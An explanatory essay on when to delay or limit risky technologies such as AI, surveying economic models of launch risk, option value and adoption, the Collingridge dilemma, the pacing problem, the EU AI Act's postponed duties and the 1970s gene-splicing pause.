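The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in 2024, with wealth as the main benefit. In his model, as Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly chance of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility.

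A simplified version shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by a share g each year and causes extinction with a yearly hazard δ, and that growth and danger both end when the planner switches it off. Let u(c) be the value of a year of life at consumption c. Another year of running the AI adds g × c × u′(c) in extra consumption, where u′ is the value of one more unit, and costs δ × u(c) in risk. The planner should stop when

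u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If g is 10 percent, δ is 1 percent, and a year of life is now worth six years of consumption, the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

| Curvature | AI runs for | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
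| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, so there is always reason to continue a little longer. With a curvature of 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. Even unlimited wealth would then make a year of life only a sixth more valuable than it is now, so nobody should accept more than a 14 percent chance of extinction to get it.

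This limit does not apply to longer lives, because an additional year can be worth about as much as the present one. A technology that doubled everyone's remaining years without making anyone richer could justify a risk of up to 50 percent, if people valued all years equally. Jones finds that the planner tolerates far more risk when AI also reduces mortality. Bostrom's thresholds are so high because he counts mainly years of life and applies only mild curvature (0.26) to them. Someone who expects AI to bring mostly wealth should want much more safety before going ahead than someone who expects it to end aging.

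### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's choice to count only existing people a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies, while policymakers may read his paper as a recommendation. Haggstrom also doubts that the calculation captures what living people want. Many care about their descendants and about the world continuing, and he expects most would refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of extinction in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. If so, going ahead for their own good would be paternalism. He thinks no one should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

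Bostrom discusses concern for others, but only for people already alive. An old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and a young person may want an earlier one for a parent's sake, so he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. This leaves out concern for grandchildren who have not been born.

Another critic started from Bostrom's footnote, which says that x can stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. Suppose someone offered to kill 97 percent of people at random and give the other 3 percent lives of 1,400 years. The go/no-go calculation treats this offer as equal to a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the offer horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations would find the gamble worse, because the offer would leave some 240 million survivors who could have children, while the gamble would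 probably leave nobody.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He also said that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology proceed, and that the lottery would lead to very unequal lives. These last two points are reasons to reject the lottery but not to accept the gamble, so the objection still shows that expected years of life are a poor guide by themselves.

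A commenter on Bostrom's paper pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on even a very slim chance of immortality. If any of them had gambled and lost, nobody would be alive now. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as a complete morality, but thinks it is worth studying as one part of a more plausible mixture of moral views. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than about all possible future people. The commenter agreed that governments give future people less weight, but thought that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily.

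Even a moderate concern for the future substantially lowers the highest risk at which launching is worthwhile. Suppose someone values humanity's survival, apart from the survival of people now living, as much as the long lives that a successful launch would bring to everyone alive. With Bostrom's death rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year, that risk falls from about 19 to about 10 percent. If they value humanity's survival nine times as much, it falls to about 2 percent. With the actual death rate, all three figures would be lower.

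Bostrom's calculation also treats death as the worst outcome. If a failed launch could instead leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude, the acceptable risk would be lower, even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the date of superintelligence. He also worries that a delay could go on forever, because whenever the planned date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, especially if they are neither old nor ill.

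## Waiting in order to learn

In the calculations so far, waiting helped because people used the time to make the technology safer, as in Li Gan's model. But waiting can also help when nobody changes the technology. If a year of testing would show whether a new device is dangerous, its builders could wait for the result and launch the device only if it proved safe. Economists use the term "option value" for what people gain by learning more before they make a choice they cannot undo.

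### A choice that nobody can undo

Suppose that launching a technology today has a 90 percent chance of producing a gain of 100 and a 10 percent chance of producing a loss of 500, and that nobody can reverse the launch. On average, launching is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

An ordinary cost-benefit sum compares this 40 with the zero from never launching, and recommends launching.

Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal which case holds. The builders would launch only in the good case and lose nothing in the bad one. Waiting is then worth 90 on average a year from now, or 85.7 today at a discount rate of 5 percent, which is more than twice the value of launching at once. The ordinary calculation does not include this value because it leaves out the possibility of launching later.

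If the year reveals nothing, the builders face the same gamble twelve months later, and waiting is worth 40 / 1.05 = 38.1. The gain comes entirely from the information, which is worth 47.6, while the delay itself lowers the value by 1.9. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* states the general rule that people gain nothing by delay if they cannot resolve their ignorance.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information it yields is poor. Suppose a year of testing detects a dangerous technology with probability s and never flags a safe one as dangerous. Waiting is then worth (40 + 50s) / 1.05, which is more than 40 whenever s is above 4 percent. Even tests that miss 19 out of 20 dangerous technologies would justify the wait, because the loss from a year's delay is so small compared with a loss of 500.

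The value of learning justifies only a limited delay. If each year of testing exposes half of the dangers that earlier tests missed, waiting one year is worth 61.9, two years 70.3, three years 72.3 and four years 71.5. The builders should therefore launch after three years if the tests have found no danger, since the chance that the technology is dangerous will have fallen to about 1.4 percent. Option value is also a reason not to ban a technology permanently. If the chance of danger were 20 percent, launching today would be worth −20, and a simple choice between launching now and never launching would favor a ban, but waiting a year to learn whether the technology is dangerous would be worth 76.2.

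*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the idea for decisions about land. A government that preserves a valley can still build on it later if it turns out to have little value, but cannot restore the valley after building if people come to prize it. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year, the "irreversibility effect", which holds that someone who expects better information before the next decision should keep more options open now. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for this effect in subjects' choices.

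Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied the same reasoning to business investment. *Beyond Puts and Calls*, an introduction to option pricing, lists their three conditions: the decision is irreversible, can be postponed, and has an uncertain outcome. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) compares their measure with the environmental economists' "quasi-option value", which is slightly different. In the example, the quasi-option value is 47.6, the amount that the information adds to the value of waiting. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 45.7, the amount by which waiting beats launching now, because it also subtracts the loss from a year's delay.

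This argument depends on the launch being irreversible. If the builders could withdraw the technology once harm appeared, launching would itself be a test. If withdrawal limited the loss to 40 instead of 500, launching now would be worth 86, slightly more than waiting. The case for waiting to learn therefore depends on how much harm people would suffer before they noticed it and stopped, and on whether they could find out in any other way. Economists who have modeled AI regulation disagree mainly about the second point.

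### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns simply by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy, such as banking or education, can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and these suffer damages in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

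They illustrate this with a 20 percent chance that a disaster lies ahead, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. If there is to be a disaster, it arrives after 20 years on average. Every year without one is mild evidence that none is coming, and after t such years the chance is

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds its expected loss. That loss is the chance that the disaster strikes this year, times the chance that the sector could not switch back, times the damage from being stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance of being stuck at one half, let damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and discount future output at 4 percent. Both technologies start equally good, and the old one improves by 2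 percent a year. The table applies the switching formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one lies ahead | Sectors switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is gradual because sectors with small potential damages can switch while the risk is still considerable, but the most dangerous sectors should wait until the risk is almost gone. Adoption also speeds up over time. The faster-growing technology comes into use earlier because its advantage over the old one soon becomes noticeable, but after about 22 years its adoption should fall behind that of the slower-growing technology.

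This happens because a more capable technology also does more damage in this model, and a sector that cannot switch back suffers that damage every year from then on. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of the losses is about 71 times the first year's loss if they grow by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if they grow by 3.8 percent. The benefits of a safe technology grow in the same way, so delaying it by one year sacrifices about 0.2 percent of their value at the faster growth rate, compared with 1.4 percent at the slower one.

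Acemoglu and Lensman's result that faster growth calls for slower adoption depends on large damages. If a sector's damages would be smaller than its output, faster growth calls for faster adoption, though it should still be gradual. They also assume that people care only about average outcomes, so their planner's caution comes entirely from irreversibility, not from any dislike of risk.

Private firms would switch too early, because they bear only part of the damage they cause. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a firm whose sector would cause damages of four times its output bears only half of them. All sectors would then have switched after about 31 years in the slower-growth case, compared with 43 under the best policy. Firms may also switch in the wrong order. Disinformation, for example, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would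 then have no reason to wait. A uniform tax would slow every sector without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while letting the others choose freely, is better than having no policy.

The weak point in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is its assumption that people learn about the technology's risks even when no sector uses it. In the slower-growth case, no sector uses the technology for the first 18 years, yet the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20 to 9 percent over that time. They argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible if researchers are testing the technology or people elsewhere are using it. If nobody were doing either, 18 years without a disaster would be little evidence that the technology is safe.

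### Learning through use

The economist Joshua Gans (not the Li Gan of the earlier sections) makes the opposite assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his two-period model, only real use can reveal harm, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If half of all possible users adopt a harmful technology in the first period, there is a 50 percent chance that it will be found to be harmful before the second.

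Suppose each period of full use brings either a gain of 100 or a net loss of 500, with the second period discounted by 5 percent. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below one in six. Now suppose the chance of harm is 25 percent, but full use in the first period shows whether the technology is harmful, and people can abandon it if it is. The first period loses 50 on average. In the second, people have a 75 percent chance of gaining 100 and otherwise stop, which is worth 71.4 today. The expected total is 21.4, so adoption is worthwhile despite the expected first-period loss, and with these payoffs it remains so up to a 28 percent chance of harm.

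The experiment does more harm if the first users cannot abandon the technology. The table shows the best share of adoption in the first period under Gans's assumptions, with the payoffs above. The last column assumes laboratory tests that expose half of all harmful technologies without anyone adopting them. Gans uses these tests to represent Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Laboratory tests, irreversible |
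|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 0% |
| 18% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Laboratory tests can make it worthwhile to delay adoption until the results are in, but they never give anyone a reason to adopt earlier. When adoption is irreversible, learning by use can either slow or speed it. At a 15 percent chance of harm, the prospect of learning lowers the best initial level of adoption from all users to 57 percent, so that fewer are trapped if the technology proves harmful. At 18 percent, it raises that level from zero to 45 percent, because use by some is the only way to find out whether the rest can safely adopt.

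Charlier argues in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that Henry's irreversibility effect can disappear if only an irreversible commitment produces the information. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

Gans's case for early adoption works only if people survive the first period and can act on what they learn. He is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, harms he considers similar to those of earlier information technology. The argument fails for a technology that might kill everyone, because if it did, nobody would be left to use what was learned.

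It also assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to use. If a trial with 1 percent of users revealed almost as much as full adoption, there would be no reason to expose the other 99 percent. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles recommend a policy of this kind in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The regulator either releases an algorithm at once or tests it on a limited scale and then decides whether to release or withdraw it. Gans himself, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), also recommends running more small-scale experiments instead of pausing AI development. Most people would still be waiting during such an experiment, so in practice his advice is closer to delaying wide use than to full-speed adoption.

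People can also make a technology easier to abandon. Gans points to nuclear power, where military criteria shaped the choice of reactor designs and the industry then found it hard to switch to others. He suggests that governments fund several approaches to AI, so that there is an alternative if regulators discover harm in the dominant one.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. Evidence about whether the technology is good or bad can come from greater scale, the passage of time, or both together, as when a side effect appears only after enough people have used a product for enough years.

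The company knows at least as much as the regulator and possibly much more. It also leans toward risk, because it captures a larger share of the gains than society does or bears a smaller share of the harms. The regulator does not know what the company has learned or how strongly it leans toward risk, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives society the best outcome under the least favorable combination of these two unknowns.

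The answer is a speed limit that adapts to evidence. At each date, the regulator sets the limit at the scale she would choose if she controlled the technology herself, given what she knows. She charges the company nothing for staying within it. If the company scales up to the limit, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company stops short, it must have seen bad news or a reason to expect some. Because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, news bad enough to make it stop would make society want to stop too. In both cases, society does at least as well as it would under the regulator's direct control.

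She could not guarantee more than this, because the company might know nothing she does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar result for learning by use alone.

Among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is also the only one that a regulator would never want to replace partway through, provided there are finitely many levels of technology. By contrast, a regulator who set a moratorium with a fixed end date would want to lift it early if a year of evidence showed that the technology was safe, and to extend it if the evidence showed new dangers. Companies that foresee this have reason to doubt the announced date.

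The theorem does not settle Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman, because the limit depends on how the regulator learns. A regulator who learns mainly from use would let the technology grow early, while one who learns mainly from tests would start with a low limit and raise it as good results came in. Koh and Sanguanmoo show which form of rule is safest when the regulator cannot see what the company knows, but they leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

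The guarantee would also fail for a company more cautious than society, such as a drug maker that fears lawsuits over a useful medicine, because a cap cannot make a company move faster. The model has only one company, so it doesn't account for rivals that could keep scaling up outside the limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo apply their view to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In June 2026 they judged that the letter seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by continuing. This is some evidence for learning by use, but weaker evidence that the proposal was a mistake at the time. In the example at the start of this section, waiting a year is the better choice, even though it looks unnecessary afterwards in the nine cases out of ten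 where the technology turns out to be safe.

### Telling the kinds of learning apart

People can decide which model fits a technology by looking at who discovered its earlier harms. If testers found most of them before release, society loses little knowledge by delaying wide use. If users found most of them, delaying release may only postpone the discoveries. Both patterns occur with drugs. Trials catch many dangers, but some drugs are later withdrawn because of harms that trials missed.

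Gans suggests a reason to expect one pattern or the other. Test results carry over well when a technology behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as medicines and building materials mostly do, but badly when people change their behavior in response to it. For example, a test might show that students can use a chatbot to write essays, but not what schools will look like once every student has one and teachers have adapted.

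Rarer harms take more users to detect. If a product seriously injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people has a 26 percent chance of seeing even one case, while a release to 30,000 has a 95 percent chance, so detecting the injury doesn't require millions of users. If the injury instead takes five years to appear, a regulator learns much more from a modest five-year trial than from adding users for a few months, when no injuries would have appeared yet. Evidence about how rare and how delayed the harms from similar products were can therefore help a regulator decide whether to ask for more users or more time.

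The value of waiting also depends on the number of actors. Gans notes that one country can learn from adoption in another, so each has an incentive to let others take the risk, and overall there tends to be too little learning. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption may be nearly correct for a country that waits while its neighbors use a technology, since evidence arrives whether or not that country adopts it. If every country waits, the evidence has to come from laboratories and trials.

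The hardest case is a technology whose harms appear only once it is widely used, when nobody can withdraw it. Waiting then produces little information, because most of it comes after launch, when it is too late. David Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, and it is a particular problem for anyone who hopes to use a delay to write rules.

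## Time for rules: the Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments can control it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Sollie, in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, gives the example of ARPANET, the predecessor of the internet, whose designers were building a network for universities and the military. A legislator in 1975 who wanted to protect children on social media would have had nothing to regulate. By 2015, a large advertising industry and much of everyday life depended on social media.

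Sollie argues that the Collingridge dilemma is not a true dilemma. According to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Collingridge himself criticised it and proposed ways to keep technologies controllable. Extra time helps lawmakers if they learn about a technology faster than people come to depend on it.

### How a technology becomes hard to change

A technology becomes entrenched when people have adjusted so many other things to it that changing it means changing those things too. This happened with leaded petrol. At a conference in 1925, Yandell Henderson, a professor of physiology at Yale, warned that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease, and that the poisoning would develop gradually and insidiously (European Environment Agency, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). The United States adopted leaded petrol anyway. Refiners and car makers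 then designed fuels and engines to suit each other, and Britain did not end general sales until 2000. Ignorance was not the whole problem in 1925, because Henderson's prediction was not enough to make the government act.

Collingridge thought that entrenchment also weakens criticism. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes his "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. When a few experts dominate a field, their mistakes can become official policy, as when Kehoe's findings led to a wrong limit for safe exposure. Collingridge also believed that experts who work for large companies and governments tend to be too optimistic and to neglect the human side of a technology. Competition makes this worse because once rival firms or countries all expect the same technology to dominate, they compete to improve it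 and stop looking for alternatives.

One of Collingridge's cases, which he called the hedging circle, comes from energy planning. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast demand on the high side and build large power stations to meet it. Electricity is then plentiful, consumers use more of it, the forecast seems to have been right, and the planners repeat the process. Smaller stations or better insulation might have served people equally well, but each round makes them look like the riskier choice.

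An industry can also become entrenched before the evidence is clear. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* describes politicians who wanted sustainable biofuels but could not tell whether the fuels were sustainable. They did not adapt their policies while the evidence remained inconclusive, and the sugar industry gained a firm hold on production and on how people discussed its benefits. More time would have helped these politicians only if they had also kept the industry from expanding.

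### Choices that are cheap to correct

Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work, including his remedy. He assumed, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that people will make mistakes however carefully they plan. He therefore preferred corrigible decisions, meaning ones that people can correct easily once they notice an error. He also preferred decisions with a low control cost, his term for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. If nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing an option with low fixed costs, because abandoning it wastes less money.

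Suppose a city expects to need ten units of generating capacity. One large power station would cost $800 million, and ten small ones would cost $100 million each. If demand reaches the forecast, the large station saves $200 million. If demand is only half the forecast, the city can stop after five small stations and save $300 million. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of low demand is above 40 percent. This assumes the city can see how demand is developing before it orders the sixth station.

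Building in small steps provides some of the option value of waiting without stopping all work. By contrast, Collingridge found that system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle had long lead times, large units and high capital costs, and depended on specialised infrastructure. Such projects may be economical if the original decision was right, but a wrong decision takes a long time and a lot of money to correct.

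Genus and Stirling point out that the gradual change Collingridge favored fits poorly with problems such as climate change that call for fast, large-scale action. Collingridge also did not explain how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how people with little power could influence decisions about it. He wanted interest groups to share decisions, each with a veto. Vetoes would make it harder to rush into a bad commitment, but also harder to pass a law. Moving in small steps is also safer only if small failures happen before large ones.

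### How regulators have managed in practice

Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews some forty years of mostly environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. If the dilemma were as severe as its shortest statements suggest, regulators would almost always fail. Parson separates what people know about a risk from how much power they have to control it. The table summarises his six kinds of risk.

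| Kind of risk | Early knowledge | Power to control | Record | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pollutants from new technology | Good | Contested at first, then sufficient | Better | Car exhaust |
| Rare failures of complex systems | Weak | Strong | Better | Nuclear power, airliners |
| Extreme risks from experiments | Very weak | Very strong | Better | Gene splicing, particle colliders |
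| Newly discovered causes of harm | Weak until late | Weak, since the product is in wide use | Worse | Smog, damage to the ozone layer |
| Harms that depend on how people respond | Weak | Weak, since users are many and scattered | Worse | Smartphones, genetic enhancement |
| Loosely defined technologies | Weak | Weak, since rules miss their target or are easy to evade | Worse | AI, nanotechnology |

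When a technology emits familiar pollutants, regulators know what to limit before it spreads. A new engine still burns fuel, and chemists know what comes out of the exhaust. According to Parson, supporters of regulation often lose the first political fights but win later, as the pollution grows and engineers show that cleaner products are affordable. Delaying such a technology would give supporters time to win the argument, and they would need few new discoveries to do so.

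Nuclear power was Collingridge's strongest example of the dilemma, but Parson counts it as a success. He notes that radiation from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania is projected to cause no deaths. The projected toll from Chernobyl is about 4,000, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone. Both men could be right, because Collingridge was also concerned with how long large reactors take to build and how much they cost to abandon, which death counts do not measure. Parson also lists radioactive waste and the diversion of material to weapons as unresolved risks.

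Governments have strong control over risky experiments because they pay for much of the research. The 1974 pause on gene splicing gave experts time to assess the danger, as did a later one on making dangerous influenza viruses more transmissible. The gene-splicing experiments then went ahead without disaster. Parson admits this could mean either that the assessment was good or that everyone was lucky.

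A delay is least likely to reveal kinds of harm that nobody yet knows about. Companies began to sell chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and later in spray cans, in the 1930s. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. A five-year delay in the 1930s would almost certainly not have revealed the problem, since nobody was looking for damage in the stratosphere.

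### When the law moves too slowly

Rules can also be late because legislatures and agencies work slowly. Gary Marchant and his co-authors (2011) called this the pacing problem. They argued that laws tend to reflect the technology that existed when legislators wrote them, and that legislatures, agencies and courts are becoming slower to update them while technology changes faster.

*Synthetic biology regulation in Europe* gives the example of European law, which separates genetically modified organisms kept in contained settings from those deliberately released into the environment. This distinction made sense when genetic engineering had few uses, but it does not suit a biosensor that uses engineered organisms to detect arsenic. Regulators have not adapted the rules, or how they apply them, to let such a project go ahead. They have been flexible enough to let textile dye houses use products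 of synthetic biology, but with considerable extra work and cost.

The pacing problem concerns how fast law changes compared with technology, while the Collingridge dilemma concerns whether people learn about a technology's harms before or after they commit to it. A parliament that could pass any law in a day would have no pacing problem, but it still would not know which law to pass for a technology whose effects nobody understood. Perfect forecasts would remove the dilemma, but a law that took seven years to pass could still arrive too late.

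Delay helps with each problem in a different way. Suppose a law takes six years from first proposal to enforcement and a new generation of the technology appears every two years, so the law takes effect three generations behind. If delay stretches that interval to three years, the law is only two generations behind. This works even if nobody learns anything new, but officials must keep drafting at the same speed, and they may relax if the technology seems less urgent. Cutting the lawmaking time from six years to three would work better, because the law would be one and a half generations behind without any delay to the technology.

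The two problems occur together in AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material) spread faster than governments could develop policy, and that many risks became apparent only after it was widely deployed.

### Limited use compared with a ban

A delay can deal with the dilemma itself if some people use the technology while most wait. Suppose 10,000 people start to use a new product and the number of users doubles every year. The product harms one user in a thousand, but only after five years of use. When the first ten cases appear, 320,000 people are using it, and many will have arranged their work or homes around it. If a regulator instead holds the number at 10,000 for five years, the same ten cases appear at the same time, but only 10,000 people have to switch to something else.

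If the regulator bans the product for five years and then lifts the ban, the first users start five years later, and the harm again appears when there are 320,000 of them. Nobody learns anything in the meantime unless evidence comes from laboratories or other countries. For example, when European governments held up approvals of genetically modified crops around the turn of the century, American farmers were already growing them, so evidence continued to accumulate.

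Limited use has drawbacks too. If the product turns out to be safe, some 310,000 people will have gone without it by the fifth year. The early users and sellers may form a lobby, as the sugar industry did with biofuels. And 10,000 scattered users, like the laboratory tests discussed earlier, may not reveal a harm that arises only when almost everyone uses the product. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* describes the introduction of such technologies as a social experiment. To detect such harms, it may be better to limit use by place or profession than by number. A regulator could let one town or profession adopt the technology fully and see how people adjust, while everyone else keeps their old arrangements.

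### Does early control stifle useful technology?

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer objects that the dilemma leads people toward the precautionary principle, the view that nobody should use an innovation until its developers can show that it is harmless. He argues that such rules address hypothetical harms and make developers ask permission for uses that might be valuable. He also complains that people who call for early governance rarely explain what the rules should be. He thinks societies usually adapt to new technologies by muddling through.

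Some evidence supports his view. The studies of drug approval discussed earlier found large losses from keeping effective medicines off the market, and the arsenic biosensor shows that an early rule can become entrenched. Laws are hard to repeal, so a legislature that waits to see which harms are real also keeps its options open.

But the option to regulate later loses value as more people depend on the technology. In the example above, a legislature that did nothing for five years would face 32 times as many users as one that had capped the number. Thierer's advice to adapt as problems arise works best when the harm is reversible. Parson makes a similar point about his own success stories, such as governments letting millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaning them up afterwards. These count as successes only if nature recovers and nothing collapses suddenly in the meantime. He adds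 that some capabilities become very hard to control once they spread. When he wrote, gene-editing kits were starting to sell for about $200, and he thought the only choices left were to intervene early in research or hope for the best.

Regulators can also act early without making a permanent rule. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the dilemma results from human decisions and institutions, and points out that Collingridge wanted governance that adapts to new evidence. Parson likewise wants regulators to act before they know exactly which controls are best and then adjust the controls, as with Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit. He acknowledges that this raises questions of accountability, since it would transfer some authority from elected legislatures to technical agencies. Thierer's objection is therefore strong against bans and rigid rules,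 but weaker against a limit on use that expires unless regulators find a reason to renew it.

### The postponement of the EU AI Act's duties

The European Union tried to regulate a technology fairly early with its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices and places heavy duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. These providers must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

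These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026, less than a week before the first deadline, an amending law postponed it by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2028. Companies could continue to develop and sell both kinds of AI in the meantime.

When the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it explained that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, and that some national governments had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. It argued that starting without them would raise costs and slow innovation. It proposed that the duties begin a set time after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than the two new dates. Legislators preferred fixed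 dates, which are easier to plan for but mean that the duties apply whether or not the standards are ready.

The reasons fit a pacing problem more than a Collingridge dilemma. Legislators had already decided what they wanted companies to do, but the standards bodies and national governments needed longer than planned to prepare. Some postponement was reasonable, since a small company would struggle to prove it met a requirement nobody had specified in detail.

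Civil-society groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the change, arguing that it weakened protections for fundamental rights. The Act supports their concern because it mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A later start therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption, some for as long as they remain in use. Employers and banks also have 16 more months to build their procedures around systems that nobody has had to check against the Act. The postponement may also make later deadlines less credible, because companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money that their competitors could put off spending.

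*The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) objects that the Act relies on risk categories that legislators defined in advance, as if they could already know where the dangers were. This criticism would apply even if the duties had started on time. It is fair but somewhat overstated, because the Act lets the Commission revise the list of high-risk uses without a new law. The list is therefore easier to correct than the rest of the Act, provided the Commission receives evidence that would justify a revision.

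The postponement makes such evidence harder to get. One of the postponed duties requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while they operate, so that people can later trace what went wrong. Without these records, regulators will have less information about how the systems behaved during the extra 16 months. Legislators could have kept the original date for this duty alone, although companies would have had to start without an agreed standard for the records.

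## Time for safety research, and when a pause does most

Much of what officials need to know to regulate a technology comes from researchers, who can also make the technology safer. In Gan's basic scenario, each month of research reduces later danger by the same proportion, no matter when it takes place. Real researchers can study only what exists at the time, so a pause before anyone builds a technology may be worth more or less than a pause afterwards.

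### The pause on gene splicing

In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how to join a piece of foreign DNA to a small ring of bacterial DNA and have bacteria copy the result. They used a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already postponed a plan to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into such bacteria, because colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and settled in people.

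In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published the letter that asked for a pause on experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that they were judging possible dangers, since hardly any experimental data existed.

As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. They advised against a few experiments altogether. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much American medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

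The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary careful laboratory work (P1) to sealed facilities with airlocks (P4). They also graded the bacteria, and for riskier experiments researchers had to use a weakened strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built a strain that needed nutrients unavailable in the gut and died when exposed to bile salts.

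Other researchers tested how dangerous the ordinary laboratory strain was. British volunteers swallowed it, and it disappeared from their guts within days. Infectious-disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that foreign genes would not turn it into an epidemic strain. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. In 1979 they reported that live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the animals with the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines that year and in the following years, until most of this work needed only P1 precautions.

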